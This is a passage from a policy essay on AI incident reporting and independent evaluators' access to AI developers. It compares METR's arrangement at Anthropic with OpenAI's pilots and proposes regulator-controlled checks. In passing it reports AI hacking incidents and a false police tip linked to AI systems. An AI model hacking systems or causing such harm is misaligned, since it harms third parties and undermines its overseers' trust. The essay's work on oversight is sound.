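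A company may report an incident late because it is slow to notice it or because it waits to report it. Reporting deadlines usually address only the second problem. They start when the company discovers the incident, which also gives it less reason to look. If a company takes 60 days to discover an incident and must report it within 15 days of discovery, the authorities may not hear until day 75. With a three-day deadline, they may still not hear until day 63, so faster detection could help far more.

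The law could therefore require developers to search their records for incidents at least every month, and have evaluators check how well the search works. It should cover small incidents too, since California's deadline applies only to critical ones and probably wouldn't have covered the false police tip.

Outsiders also need the records behind a report, because companies tend to interpret their own accidents generously. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

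### What an adequate check would need

The arrangements of autumn 2026 give outsiders more access than they had a year earlier, but the companies still control the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | An adequate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | A regulator |
| What the evaluator sees | Almost everything the company's risk team sees | Selected models and records | Any relevant record, by legal right |
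| Who decides on redactions | Anthropic, within limits | OpenAI, within limits | An independent body, with the full text going to the regulator |
| Who can act on a bad finding | Anthropic | OpenAI | A regulator that can stop training, internal use or release |

The evaluators also need enough people and computing power. A team of six might examine one training run well, but it can't watch a large company around the clock. Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can't repeat a test, a company can dismiss a bad result as a fluke.

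More access also creates risks. An evaluator who works inside several developers could leak one company's methods to another, or become an easy target for spies. Separate teams for each company and secure equipment on site would reduce these risks but make the work more expensive.

Government power to stop a company's work also needs limits. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline with a letter that gave the public no clear standard for judging the decision. A regulator acting on an evaluator's finding should have to cite the rule the company broke and the evidence, and a court should be able to review the order within days. The regulator could show secret evidence to the judge in private, so protecting a company's methods needn't prevent a fair hearing.
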